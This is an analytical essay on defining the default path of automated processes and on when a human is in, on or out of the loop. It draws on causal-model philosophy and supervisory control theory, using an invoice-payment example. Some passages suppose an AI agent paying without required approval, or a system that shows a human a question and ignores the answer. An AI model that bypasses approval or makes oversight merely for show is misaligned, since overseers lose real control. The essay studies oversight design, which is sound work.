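*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found software developers doing oversight work at all of these times. The developers it studied set controls before giving a coding agent any instructions, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the results. They also planned the work with the agent before it started. Baum and Laux's scheme doesn't quite cover this planning, which precedes the agent's actions, like an anticipatory limit, but concerns a single task. If the agent can't begin until the developer agrees to the plan, she is in the loop for that task.

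Every design decision limits what a system will do later, so Baum and Laux have to explain how anticipatory intervention differs from ordinary design. They say it must have three features. First, the person intervening sets the limit during the system's service life, for a process in live use. Second, she sets it for a particular deployment rather than for the system in general. The third feature, which they consider the most important, is that she can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limit.

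If the accounts office chose the €5,000 threshold in version D for its own suppliers and can change it, the choice is an anticipatory intervention, even if nobody has changed it in years. If the vendor built the same figure into every copy and offers no setting for it, the threshold is part of the design. The same invoices wait for approval either way. The possibility of revision might not be enough to separate the two cases, because a vendor that sends out monthly updates can revise almost anything. But the vendor's figure still doesn't count as an anticipatory intervention, because the vendor didn't choose it for one company's circumstances.

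If setting a limit is an intervention, a path shaped by that limit may not be a default path. Suppose the car's owner has raised the trigger distance for emergency braking from 20 metres to 30. If her choice counts as an intervention, the car's default is still to brake at 20 metres, even though it now brakes at 30. If her choice doesn't count, she seems to have no corrective role in braking.

Whether a change counts as an intervention depends on the period being considered. Baum and Laux note that anticipatory and asynchronous interventions act on the process, not on an individual decision. For an emergency on a particular day, the 30-metre setting is part of the process, and the car follows its default path if nobody interferes that day. Over the whole period since the car left the factory, the owner's change to the setting was an intervention, and the default was 20 metres. A passenger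 needs the comparison for the single emergency, while an investigator who wants to know whether the new setting prevented a crash needs the comparison with the factory default.

Some limits set in advance also determine when a person becomes involved later. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents need such limits because correcting every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and correcting patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent harm that becomes visible only then. Its limits include tripwires and levels of uncertainty at which the agent hands over to a person. That person is in the loop for that case if the agent waits for them, like the clerk with an invoice above €5,000, and on the loop if the agent alerts them and carries on.

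### Whether the definition is circular

A critic could object that Baum and Laux's definition of the default is circular, because it refers to agents external to the "primary process". We can't tell who is external until we know which process is primary, but the primary process seems to be the one that runs when nobody external intervenes. This matters in the case of the manager's freeze, because the facts about the office don't determine whether she was external to that process.

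The circularity disappears if we can describe the process without using "default" or "outside". We could list its steps: the invoice arrives, the software checks it, half an hour passes and the software pays. Anyone whose act is not on the list is then outside. Baum and Laux's definitions take the process as given, so they are compatible with this approach. Which steps belong on the list depends on what we want to know, as it did for the finance director and the supplier. A causal modeller makes a similar choice about which variables have equations and which take their values from outside. If the model included everything, nobody would be outside it to intervene.

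This reply removes the circularity but can be abused. Suppose the company adds a "confirm" button to version B and describes its process as "producing confirmed payments". No payment can be confirmed without the clerk, so this description puts her in the loop, and the company can advertise that. But the money still leaves after 30 minutes whether or not she presses the button. To prevent this, the description should identify the output by its effect on other people, here the money leaving the account, and the company should settle the description before anything goes wrong.

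An auditor who distrusts the company's choice of boundary can also ask for the whole equation, P = (1 − O) × (1 − M). It gives the result for every combination of actions by the clerk and the manager, and it is true wherever the boundary lies, because the boundary only determines which of those results the company calls the default.

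## Default and deviant states in theories of causation

The equation for the accounts office gives the result for every combination of acts, but it does not always show which act caused the result. Two situations can have the same equations and values and still seem to have different causes. Many philosophers have therefore added information to causal models about which values of each variable are default and which are deviant.

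### Two stories with the same equations

In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow (2022) compares an assassination with a tornado. In the first story, an MI6 agent and a CIA agent both plan to kill a foreign president. The CIA agent has hidden explosives in the palace but gives up the plan after seeing the MI6 agent hand poison to the president's chef. The chef poisons the food, and the president eats it and dies. In the second story, Aunt Em sees a tornado coming and runs to the storm cellar. The tornado destroys her house, but she is unharmed.

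Four variables are enough for either story:

| Variable | Assassination | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | The MI6 agent hands over the poison | A tornado comes |
| Y = 1 | The chef poisons the food | Aunt Em is in the cellar |
| Z = 1 | The CIA agent sets off the explosives | The house is still standing |
| E = 1 | The president dies | Aunt Em survives |

In both stories, Y = X, Z = 1 − X, and E is 1 if either Y or Z is 1. X is 1, so Y is 1, Z is 0 and E is 1. Yet the MI6 agent seems to have caused the president's death, while Aunt Em seems to have survived in spite of the tornado.

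Under the but-for test, neither the MI6 agent's act nor the tornado is a cause. If the MI6 agent had not handed over the poison, the CIA agent would have used the explosives. Without the tornado, the house would have stood and Aunt Em would have been safe in it. The usual remedy for backup causes is to hold Z at its actual value of 0 while changing X. E then becomes 0, so the MI6 agent's act counts as a cause, but so does the tornado. Any rule based only on equations and values has to treat the two alike.

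Gallow distinguishes the two cases by what Z = 0 stands for. In the assassination case, it means that the CIA agent does nothing, which is a default state. In the tornado case, it means that the house is in ruins, which is a deviant state. Gallow traces the consequences of a cause forward step by step, and under his rules we can skip default consequences but not deviant ones. We can therefore ignore the unused explosives and follow the poison from the agent to the chef to the president. With the tornado, we have to follow both Aunt Em's flight to the cellar and the loss of the house. If neither had happened, she would have been outside the cellar with her house intact and would have lived, so her survival is not an effect of the tornado.

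Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, gives another such pair of stories. In the first, a tax proposal needs one more vote, and Sammy votes for it. This frees Tammy to vote against it, though she would have supported it if necessary. Sammy's vote caused the proposal to pass. In the second, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps aside. The boulder did not cause him to survive, but with a suitable choice of variables, both stories have the same equations.

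McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* describes an example of a precaution, a neighbourhood patrol, from the philosopher Ned Hall, whose work helped to start this debate. On one night the patrol stops a burglar and so causes a family to sleep undisturbed. On another night no burglar comes, and the patrol does not cause the family's undisturbed sleep, although it would have if one had come. Hall argued that equations alone could not distinguish the two nights and that a theory of causation needs defaults to do so. The clerk who watches a genuine invoice go through is like the patrol on the second night.

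### What makes a value the default

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) defines a variable's default value as the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. Some states sustain themselves until something else changes them, and we rely on a scientific or everyday theory to identify them. In Newton's physics, a moving object keeps its velocity, while in Aristotle's it comes to rest unless something keeps pushing it.

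The default can also depend on the level of analysis. In everyday biology, a person stays alive unless something kills her, so being alive is the default. A physiologist, who knows how much work the body does to stay alive, might call death the default. Similarly, the clerk assumes that the payment server runs unless something goes wrong, while the engineer who maintains its power and cooling may think of it as stopping unless people keep it running.

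Hitchcock adds some rules of thumb. Temporary actions and events tend to be deviant. Human actions that require voluntary movement are usually deviant, and states a person can be in without moving are usually defaults. Deviant outcomes seem to need explaining, whereas default outcomes often don't. By these rules, the clerk's silence is her default in every version of the invoice process, and approving and objecting are both deviant.

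A default is often, but not always, the absence of something. Hitchcock's example is digestion, which continues by itself unless something interferes. If a victim drinks poisoned coffee, the poison reaches his blood only if his digestion is working, which is the default.

For some variables, which Hitchcock calls inertial, the default depends on an earlier state. By default, Lazarus stays dead if he is already dead and stays alive if he is alive. Suppose one poisoner gives a victim a fast poison that kills within an hour, and another gives him a slow one that takes between one and two hours. The victim drinks both at noon and is dead by one o'clock. Either poison alone would have killed him by two o'clock, so the poisoners have the same role in the equations for that time. But once he is dead at one, being dead at two is the default, so the slow poison does not cause it.

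Whether the company has paid this invoice is also an inertial variable. On the day the invoice arrives, the default is that the company has not paid. If the software in version C pays on Monday, the default for the rest of the week is that the company has paid, and the clerk who recovers the money on Friday departs from that default.

Gallow suggests that we can also find a default by noticing what we imagine when we suppose that an event didn't happen. If we suppose that the chef didn't poison the food, we imagine him cooking an ordinary meal, not shooting the president or staging *West Side Story*. Defaults also come in degrees. For the chef, standing idle is more default than cooking an ordinary meal, which is more default than cooking a poisoned one.

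### A switch with no default

A variable may have no default value. In Gallow's example, a power cord splits into a left wire and a right wire, which lead to the same light. In the morning Filipa flips a switch from right to left, and in the evening Phoebe turns on the power. Phoebe can take credit for the light coming on, but Filipa can take credit only for the current flowing through the left wire and not the right.

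The equations are the same as in the assassination case, with X for the switch being set to the left, Y and Z for current in the left and right wires, and E for the light being on. But neither position of the switch is more default than the other, since it stays in either if nobody touches it. Under Gallow's rules, if we start from something that isn't a departure from a default, we have to follow all its consequences until they converge, so we can no longer skip the idle right wire. Reversing the state of both wires leaves the light on, so the position of the switch did not cause it to be on.

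The circuit still has a default path. If nobody touches the switch after the power comes on, the current flows through the left wire, because Filipa left the switch set to that wire. We need to know how the switch is set to find the default path, but we don't need to know which setting is normal.

### Hitchcock's principle and his test

Hitchcock uses defaults to determine when the but-for test is reliable. His Principle of Sufficient Reason takes its name from Leibniz, who held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Hitchcock applies the idea only to deviant values, which are departures from a default. A variable can take a deviant value only if at least one of the variables that directly influence it also takes a deviant value.

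Not every model obeys this principle, and Hitchcock's test is a way to find the parts that do. To test the connection between a possible cause and an effect, we form a network from the two variables and every variable on a path from the cause to the effect. For each variable that others in the network directly influence, we set those influences to their default values and keep any direct influences from outside the network at their actual values. If every such variable then takes its default value, the network is self-contained.

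Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and a bodyguard, who has the antidote, withholds it. Let A be 1 if the assassin adds the poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The equation is

D = A × (1 − B).

The death depends on both the assassin and the bodyguard, because the victim would have lived if either had acted differently. To test the assassin, we keep B at 0 and set A to its default of 0. D is then 0, its default, so the network from poison to death is self-contained. To test the bodyguard, we keep A at 1 and set B to its default of 0, meaning she does nothing. D is then 1, which is not its default, so this network is not self-contained. The death must be explained by the poison, which lies outside the network.

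Hitchcock proposes that in a self-contained network, people's causal judgements strongly tend to follow the but-for test. He calls an effect's dependence on something "parasitic" if the network connecting them is not self-contained, because the dependence then relies on another process. The bodyguard's omission, for example, matters only because of the poison. Hitchcock leaves open whether parasitic dependence is genuine causation, since philosophers' intuitions differ.

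### Approval and objection under the test

This test has not been part of the debate about human oversight, but it fits the invoice process well. Let R be 1 if a supplier requests payment, A be 1 if the clerk approves, O be 1 if she objects, and P be 1 if the company pays that day. All four variables have 0 as their default. Version A pays if there is a request and an approval:

P = R × A.

Version B pays if there is a request and no objection:

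P = R × (1 − O).

Suppose a request has arrived, so R = 1. In version A, setting A to 0 gives P = 0. The network from approval to payment is self-contained, and payment depends on approval, so the approval is a cause. In version B, setting O to 0 gives P = 1, which is deviant. The network from objection to payment is therefore not self-contained, and the payment depends on the clerk's silence only parasitically. Version B has the same equation as the poisoned coffee, with the request in place of the poison and the clerk in place of the bodyguard.

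The test gives these results:

| What happens | Would it have been different if the clerk had acted differently? | Is the network self-contained? | Role of the clerk's act or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: she approves and the company pays | Yes | Yes | Cause |
| Version A: she is silent and the company doesn't pay | Yes | Yes | Cause |
| Version B: she is silent and the company pays | Yes | No | Parasitic |
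| Version B: she objects and the company doesn't pay | Yes | No | Parasitic |
| Version B: she has blocked a supplier who never sends an invoice | No | Yes | Not a cause |

In the last row, unlike the others, no request has arrived (R = 0), so the company doesn't pay no matter what the clerk does. The network is then self-contained, and the but-for test correctly gives her block no causal role. Version B therefore fails the test only when there is a request for the clerk to stop.

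In version A the clerk's silence causes the invoice to stay unpaid, while in version B it is only a parasitic condition of the payment. The first result is odd, because an unpaid invoice is a default outcome and hardly seems to need a cause. But it follows from Hitchcock's rule, which applies to both default and deviant outcomes.

The test also helps with the electricity and the rented server, which the definitions of human roles left unresolved. Hitchcock treats working digestion as a background condition, and a running server is similar. The company would not have paid if the server had failed, but the server's normal running is a default and only the request starts anything, so the payment's dependence on the server is parasitic. But this gives the silent clerk in version B the same status as the power supply. To say that she failed to do something and the power supply did not, we need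 to know what her job was, which is a question about responsibility.

Gallow counts anything an effect depends on as a cause of it. If a man disables a museum's alarm and a thief then takes the jewels, disabling the alarm is a cause of the theft, even though the man only prevented something that would have prevented it. By this rule, the clerk's silence in version B is a cause of the payment. Gallow and Hitchcock would agree on what would have happened if she had objected, and would differ only on whether to call her silence a cause.

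Version B also shows that a default value and a default path are different things. The default value of P is 0, because money stays in the account unless something moves it. The default path still ends in payment, because it begins with an invoice, which is already a departure from the default. If nobody had sent an invoice, R, O and P would all be 0. In version A, the no-response path ends at the default value, while the default path ends in payment whenever the clerk approves.

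### What persists, what is usual and what ought to be

Hitchcock's definition is mostly about what persists, but other philosophers use "default" and "normal" differently. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, distinguishes several of these meanings. For the philosopher Tim Maudlin, a default is how a thing behaves when nothing external acts on it, as in Newton's physics. This notion is already causal, because "acts on" describes a cause.

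Peter Menzies, another philosopher, gave a similar account for whole systems. A system's default course is the one it takes, under the laws that govern it, when nothing outside interferes. His is the closest notion in this debate to Baum and Laux's default path, since it describes a course of events rather than the value of one variable. But a storm that brings down the power line would take the payment system off Menzies's default course just as a technician's interference would, whereas Baum and Laux's condition covers only agents.

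According to Nappo, Menzies also uses "normal" both for what happens often and for what a thing or person is supposed to do. If plants die because nobody watered them, we blame the gardener and not the Queen, because watering them was the gardener's job. In experiments, the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe and his colleagues found that people are more likely to call an action a cause if it breaks a moral or social norm.

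Halpern and Hitchcock allow one ranking to combine all these meanings. They assign a number to every possible combination of values, with higher numbers for less normal situations. To show that something was a cause, we still look for a situation in which the supposed cause and the effect are both absent, but this situation must now be at least as normal as what actually happened.

Their theory can handle the case of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as a payment that needs approval from only one of two clerks goes through if either approves. When both clerks approve, each approval seems to be a cause of the payment, but the antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of the survival. The survival would depend on the antidote only if someone had poisoned the drink. If poisoning is less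 normal than what happened, the ranking excludes that possibility, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

Nappo's sample ranking is based on how many substances people have put in the drink, so a drink with only poison ranks level with a drink with only antidote. Since a tie is allowed, the bodyguard would be a cause after all, which Nappo doesn't notice. The ranking gives the intended result only if it also counts poisoning as less normal than giving an antidote.

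Three meanings of "default" matter for automated systems: what persists, what usually happens and what ought to happen. They can give different defaults for the same invoice. Suppose that in version B the company owes a supplier money today and the clerk rarely objects. If the default is what persists, it is non-payment, because the money stays where it is until something moves it. If the default is what usually happens, it is payment. It is also payment if the default is what ought to happen, because the money is due. If the invoice is forged, however, what ought to happen is non-payment.

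Changing the criterion can reverse the results of Hitchcock's test. If we make payment the default outcome but keep silence as the clerk's default, the network from objection to payment becomes self-contained, because silence in version B now leads to the default outcome. The network from approval to payment is no longer self-contained, because silence in version A leads to non-payment, which is now a deviation. The silence in version B is then a cause, and the approval in version A is only a parasitic condition. If we also count approval as the clerk's default in version A because she nearly always approves, both networks are self-contained. Anyone who uses the test should therefore choose the criterion before seeing the result.

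### Do causal models need defaults?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer think that theories of causation don't need defaults. In an early version of their argument, quoted by Nappo, they accept that people's causal judgements respond to what is normal but regard this as a bias. They compare it to people's mistakes about probability, which nobody adds to the mathematics of probability. They also object that defaults come close to being a free parameter in an otherwise precise theory.

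They would rather improve the models. The model of the bodyguard and the unpoisoned drink leaves out whether the antidote ever neutralised any poison. Let X be 1 if there is no poison, Y be 1 if there is an antidote, N be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then

N = (1 − X) × Y,

and S is 1 if X or N is 1. The antidote can now affect survival only through N. With no poison in the drink, the victim survives whether or not there is an antidote. If we add the poison to make the antidote matter, N changes from its actual value of 0 to 1, and the rule for finding causes that they use forbids this. The bodyguard is therefore not a cause, and the theory needs no defaults to get there.

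The same repair works for the clerk who has blocked a supplier. If the software records whether an objection ever stopped a pending payment, it will show that hers never did.

Gallow is not convinced that better models will always help. The assassination and the tornado don't depend on far-fetched possibilities, and although the stories are simplified, they are easy to imagine as described. We could also imagine small networks of neurons, each either firing or dormant, that obey the equations exactly. There would then be no missing detail to add to the model.

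McDonald accepts much of Blanchard and Schaffer's approach but finds their advice to include a situation's "essential structure" too vague. Unless we know which structure is essential, we are likely to add variables until we get the answer we expected. Her own rule distinguishes two kinds of intermediate event. When Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, the breaking depends on the throw only through the rock's hitting the glass, so a model can safely omit the impact. In the poison case, the victim's survival depends both on whether neutralisation happens and, separately, on whether there is poison. McDonald requires a model to include every intermediate event of this second kind.

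McDonald's rule makes it clearer what the bodyguard model was missing, but the tornado case is harder. Suppose we add a variable for whether the cellar protects Aunt Em from the destruction of her house, which is the kind of event McDonald requires. If we hold the destruction of the house fixed and remove the tornado, Aunt Em is not in the cellar, so nothing protects her and she dies. The rule McDonald adopts for finding causes therefore still counts the tornado as a cause of Aunt Em's survival. To avoid this without defaults, we would need to find another missing variable or change that rule.

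McDonald also resists defaults because a full theory would have to say which norms count and how to weigh them when they conflict. If local conventions count, such as who may borrow pens from a department's office, then what causes what depends partly on human rules and is no longer an objective feature of the world. Hitchcock accepts that practical interests can influence our judgements about which event was the cause, but he thinks the pattern of dependence in the equations stays objective. Whether the company would have paid if the clerk had objected doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is normal.

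Nappo argues that the normality ranking often gives no guidance. In one example, an automatic switch sends a train along a mountain line or a coastal line, with a 50 per cent chance of each. When the coastal line is blocked, the switch happens to choose the mountains and the train arrives. The switch's position seems to have caused the arrival, but neither position is more usual, more proper or more natural than the other. A defender of the theory can rank them equally and get the right answer. Nappo objects that the only reason to do so is that we already know the answer. This seems too strict, since a tie is reasonable for two positions with equal chances. Gallow's theory also needs no default here, because the arrival depends on the switch when one line is blocked, unlike the light in the circuit with two working wires.

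Another of Nappo's cases is more damaging. The train goes onto a blocked mountain line, and engineers clear the line in time by activating a security system. Their action caused the train to arrive. If the engineers activate the system every day as a precaution, the action becomes normal, and a ranking that reflects this would no longer count it as a cause. Yet we still judge that it is one. A defender can reply that the action still departs from what would have happened if the engineers had done nothing. But if defenders can switch the basis of the ranking from what is usual to what persists whenever they need to, the ranking can fit almost any judgement and predicts very little. Hitchcock's definition is less exposed to this objection, because it starts from what persists and doesn't make an action a default merely because it is frequent.

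Nappo also claims that the ranking can give plainly wrong answers. In one example, Suzy throws a ball to Billy with a transparent partition between them, but Billy's dog catches the ball before it reaches the partition. The partition didn't stop the ball, yet in a simple model with a natural ranking, it counts as having done so. Adding a variable for whether the ball hits the partition solves the problem under the definition Nappo gives, although he concludes that it doesn't. Under that definition, the result must hold even when we keep other variables between cause and effect at their actual values. The ball never hit the partition. If we keep that fixed and remove the dog, Billy catches the ball, so the partition is not a cause.

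A more basic problem, which Gallow admits, is that a theory that uses defaults is incomplete until it can identify them independently. He avoids the problem by working with imaginary neurons, for which he can assume that staying dormant is the default, but an office has to decide what its defaults are. To identify the default path, it needs to know only what doing nothing means for each outsider, not whether payment is normal or proper. For the finance director, doing nothing means not freezing any payments. For a treasurer who chooses each morning which of two bank accounts the software uses, it means leaving yesterday's setting in place.

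## Which path is the default when many are possible

A process can usually follow more than one path even when no outsider intervenes. In version B, an invoice can have several outcomes without any action by the clerk or the finance director, depending on whether it matches the order and whether the account holds enough money. If an AI model does the checking and its answers are partly random, the same invoice can pass one check and fail the next.

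The order of events can matter even when nothing happens by chance. Suppose the account holds €1,000 and two invoices arrive together, one for €600 and one for €700. The software pays whichever it reaches first, and the other has to wait. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym model systems of this kind in *Causality and Decision-making*. Each component follows a fixed rule for what to do next, based on its own current behaviour and that of the components that influence it, and only one component changes at a time. The rules don't determine which component's turn comes next, so many paths are possible. In one example, a component cycles endlessly through three behaviours, and its neighbour switches permanently only if the neighbour's turn comes at one particular point in the cycle, which the rules don't guarantee.

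Baum and Laux define the default as *the* chain that unfolds without outside intervention, but Definition 2 refers to *all* default chains, which implies there can be several. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to apply the definition to one run at a time. A particular invoice on a particular day follows one path if nobody intervenes, and the process as a whole has as many default paths as there are different runs without intervention.

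### Every path, the likeliest path or the odds

Someone who asks for the default of a whole process may want a list of all the paths it could take without intervention, the most probable path, or the probability of each. Suppose that when everyone leaves version B alone, the software pays 90 of every 100 invoices correctly, rejects 8 that don't match an order, and pays 2 twice because of a bug. An auditor who asks whether a double payment can happen needs only the list. A new supplier who asks what happens to an invoice needs only the most probable path, a single payment. A finance director deciding whether to leave the office empty on a day with 500 invoices needs the probabilities, which imply about ten double payments.

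A list of possible paths doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million path from an everyday one. Giving each path a probability is more informative, but that probability depends on both how often each kind of invoice arrives and what the software does with it. If the company takes on suppliers who send messy invoices, the share of rejections rises even though the software hasn't changed. Giving separate probabilities for each kind of input is therefore safer. With version D, separating the inputs is also the only way to describe the clerk's role.

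### Splitting version D

In version D the software pays invoices up to €5,000 at once and waits for the clerk's approval of larger ones. Taken as one process, this fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions. The clerk is not in the loop, because the software pays a €4,800 invoice without her. She is not on the loop either, because Definition 2 requires every default path to end in an output, and not all of them do here. If we treat her as an outsider, a €5,200 invoice waits forever. Even if we treat her approval as a step in the process, some default paths end without a payment, because she may never answer.

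The problem goes away if we treat small and large payments as two processes. The clerk is in the loop for the large ones. The software doesn't need her for the small ones, so she is on the loop there only if she can correct something, for example by lowering the threshold after reading the log. Otherwise she is out of the loop for small payments. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" for version D is therefore right only about its large payments. If 40 of 1,000 invoices exceed the threshold, those are 4 per cent of the invoices, though perhaps most of the money.

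Baum and Laux split their self-driving car by function in the same way, but they give no rule for when to split. A natural rule is to keep dividing until the person's contribution is necessary on every path within a part or on none of them. This is easy when the deciding feature is visible at the start, like the amount on an invoice. If the software instead asks the clerk whenever its own check gives a doubtful result, the split can come only after the check. Random spot checks are harder still. If the software sends one invoice in 20 to the clerk by lot, we can't tell which part an invoice belongs to before the draw, only that she has a 5 per cent chance of being in the loop for it.

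A published threshold also gives suppliers a reason to send two invoices for €4,500 instead of one for €9,000. The software would then pay both immediately, even though the clerk should have seen the charge.

### An agent that stalls in 3 runs out of 100

Suppose an AI agent takes over the payments in version B. In 100 trial runs without intervention, it pays in 97 and stalls in 3, leaving the invoice half processed. The clerk can still object to any payment. But under a literal reading of Definition 2, she is no longer on the loop, because not *all* default paths produced an output.

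The same problem arose with a crashing server, where we could limit the definition to runs in which the system works as built. That limit is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its steps partly at random, because the same mechanism produces both the 97 payments and the 3 stalls, and there may be no specification of the steps it should take.

Which single path is most probable depends on how finely we divide the paths, so we have to group them by outcome before comparing them. If 97 per cent of runs reach the payment by 50 equally common routes, each route accounts for only 1.94 per cent of the runs. If the other 3 per cent all stall in the same way, the stall is the most probable single path.

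A threshold is more workable. We could require an output in, say, at least 95 per cent of runs without intervention.

| Reading of "all default paths produce an output" | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every possible path produces one | No |
| The most probable path produces one | Depends on how finely we divide the paths |
| The most probable outcome is an output | Yes |
| At least 95 per cent of runs produce one | Yes |
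| At least 99 per cent of runs produce one | No |

Definition 1 should probably keep its strict requirement that *no* path produce an output without the person. Suppose an agent in version A should wait for the clerk's approval but pays without it in 3 of 100 runs. If we still called the clerk "in the loop", the label would hide the payments made without her approval. A stall in version B doesn't cause this problem, because she can still object to every payment the agent tries to make.

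Trial runs can't prove a claim about all paths. Three stalls in 100 runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent for the true stall rate. An agent with a true rate of 3 per cent would still complete 100 runs without a stall about one time in 20, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. In a week with 200 invoices, the same agent would stall six times on average.

Even an accurate success rate does not determine how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter an AI agent's work, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the other 29.6 per cent. The second system's failures were probably easier to spot in advance, so reviewers could check fewer cases.

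Chance also complicates the causal model. The equation for version B, P = 1 − O, makes payment certain if the clerk stays silent. We could add a variable G, which is 1 if the agent would finish the run and 0 if it would stall, so that

P = (1 − O) × G.

But suppose the clerk objects in the twelfth minute, before the agent has made the random choices that lead to a stall. There may then be no fact about whether G is 1, only a 97 per cent chance that the company would have paid had she stayed silent. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, a thesis by Heitmann (2024), finds standard causal models poorly suited to "what if" questions whose answers are probabilities, and extends the models to systems that involve chance.

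### Human input as a fork in a tree

Chiodo and colleagues describe oracle machines that query a human. For each input, the possible answers define a tree of everything the machine could do, and a particular person's answers select one path through it. Twenty yes-or-no questions can lead to 1,048,576 different endings. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a machine could in principle ask one question with that many options instead, but no human could answer it.

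The tree is much simpler under "trivial monitoring", where the human can only stop the machine or let it finish. If we remove the branches on which the human stops the machine, every remaining path for a given input leads to the same output. The machine therefore computes a total function, which has a value for every input, and the human does not affect that value.

"The default" has a clear meaning when several paths lead to the same output, because it doesn't matter which of them we call the default. But when the human's answer affects the output, as when a driver chooses among several routes, removing the human leaves several possible outputs and nothing to select one of them.

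A complete function is not quite the same as a default path. In version A, the function specifies the amount and the supplier, but not what happens to the money if the clerk never answers.

An oracle machine also makes no random choices, whereas the agent that stalls does, so its input alone doesn't determine its output. Chiodo and colleagues note that their trees resemble those of machines that choose at random, and we could treat the agent's random draws as answers from a second outside source. But the tree would then contain stalls that no human asked for, and the function would no longer be complete.

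### Everything the uncontrolled system can do

Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, deals with systems that change through separate events, such as the arrival of a part or the failure of a machine. In their 1989 survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe such a system by the set of all event sequences, or paths, that it can physically produce.

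One example is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. An idle machine can start work. A working machine can finish, which makes it idle again, or break down. A repair returns a broken machine to idle. Possible sequences include "start", "start, finish" and "start, break down, repair, start, finish". These three states and four kinds of event allow infinitely many paths, because the machine can start again whenever it returns to idle.

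Engineers call the system to be controlled the "plant". Ramadge and Wonham consider the separate description of plant and control to be the main advantage of their model. A supervisor observes the plant's events and can disable some of them but not others. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives a breakdown as an example of an uncontrollable event. An operator can decide not to start a machine but can't prevent a running one from breaking down. A rule is "controllable" if no uncontrollable event can make the system violate it, so "the machine never breaks down" is not a controllable rule for a running machine.

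*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the traditional definition of a supervised system, in which an event can happen only if the plant can produce it at that point and the supervisor has not disabled it. Supervision can therefore only remove paths from the plant's original set, and a supervisor that disables nothing leaves that set unchanged.

The definition also allows for a supervisor that observes only some events. Its decision depends only on those events, so it must treat two sequences the same way if it observes the same events in both. For instance, if the clerk's screen doesn't show the supplier's bank details, she can't stop invoices with altered details without also stopping genuine ones.

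A traditional supervisor is like a clerk in version B who can only object. The 2026 paper is about a supervisor that can also force events, as the clerk would if she could release a payment before the half hour ran out. Her power to correct an amount goes further, because it creates a path that the software would never have taken by itself. To represent this, a modeller would have to include the correction among the events from the start.

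The theory also suggests a weaker version of "all default paths produce an output". Ramadge and Wonham mark some states as completing a task, and call a system "nonblocking" if every partial sequence can continue to a marked state. An agent that stalls but can resume by itself meets this condition, while one that freezes for good does not. But the condition is very lenient. In the machine example, the marked state is "idle", so a machine that broke down after every start and never finished a part would still be nonblocking as long as each repair succeeded.

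Supervisory control in this form ignores how likely each path is. Ramadge and Wonham contrast it with models that include probabilities, where they say listing the possible paths is usually trivial but defining a useful probability measure on them is hard. But the list can become unmanageable when several processes run side by side. In another of their examples, two users share a resource, and each can be idle, requesting it or using it. The two users have nine combined states, including one in which both use the resource at once, and ten such users would have 59,049.

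### What a missing command means

So far, removing an outsider has meant removing her interventions. When a controller sends commands continuously, we also have to decide what the machine does without them. Suppose a cart has been told to move at 2 metres per second and then loses contact with its remote controller for five seconds. If a missing command means zero speed, the cart travels 0 metres in that time, ignoring braking distance. If the last command stays in force, it travels 10 metres.

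Both rules are easy to write down. Let C be the speed the controller sends, R be 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't, L be the last speed the cart applied, and A be the speed it applies now. The rule for zero is

A = R × C,

and the rule for hold is

A = R × C + (1 − R) × L.

The rules give the same result whenever a message arrives. If R is 0, the first line gives 0 and the second gives L, which is 2 metres per second for the cart.

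Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two rules, applying zero and holding the last command, for systems that lose each message independently with the same probability. He measured performance by combining how far the system strays from its target with how much control effort it uses. Neither rule is always better, even for systems with a single variable. The result depends on how many messages are lost and on the relative weights given to straying and effort. Holding is a reasonable guess because the right command is probably close to the last one, but so is zero once a stable system has settled, because the right command then approaches zero.

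*Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (2019) cites an earlier comparison in which defaulting to zero did better when many messages were lost or when control effort carried little penalty. It uses zero in its own analysis because the mathematics is simpler, which Schenato thought was also why most researchers used it. A published model's default may therefore have been chosen because it was easy to calculate, so anyone who relies on the model should check what the real device does when no message arrives.

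For some systems, the choice matters less than the quality of the connection. One example is a single-variable system whose error doubles at every step if uncorrected. Schenato's formulas imply that no controller of the simple kind he studied can keep this system stable under either rule once a quarter or more of the messages are lost.

A third possible rule is to follow a stored plan. In *Stability-Aware Joint Communication and Control for Nonlinear Control-Non-Affine Wireless Networked Control Systems* (2025), the controller sends a plan for the next several steps along with each command, and the machine follows that plan if the connection fails. If the plan is for the cart to move at 2 metres per second for one second, at 1 metre per second for another and then stop, the cart travels 3 metres. The designer needs another rule for outages that last longer than the plan.

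Hitchcock's inertial variables, which default to their previous state, correspond to holding. If the treasurer who chooses a bank account each morning sends no choice, the software uses yesterday's account under "hold" and has no account to pay from under "zero". The treasurer does nothing in either case, so we need to know which rule the software follows to identify the default path. Designers of time-outs similarly choose a rule for when people don't answer.

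### Finding the default in a working system

The easiest way to find the default path is to read the design. In version B, the 30-minute wait is in the software's settings and the rule for paying is in its code or manual. The screen a human sees may be misleading. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a system can display a serious question to a human and then run the same way whatever the answer. They also explain that it is fairly easy to show that a system can request a human's contribution, but hard to verify that the contribution is necessary, because that requires ruling out every path on which the system does not request it.

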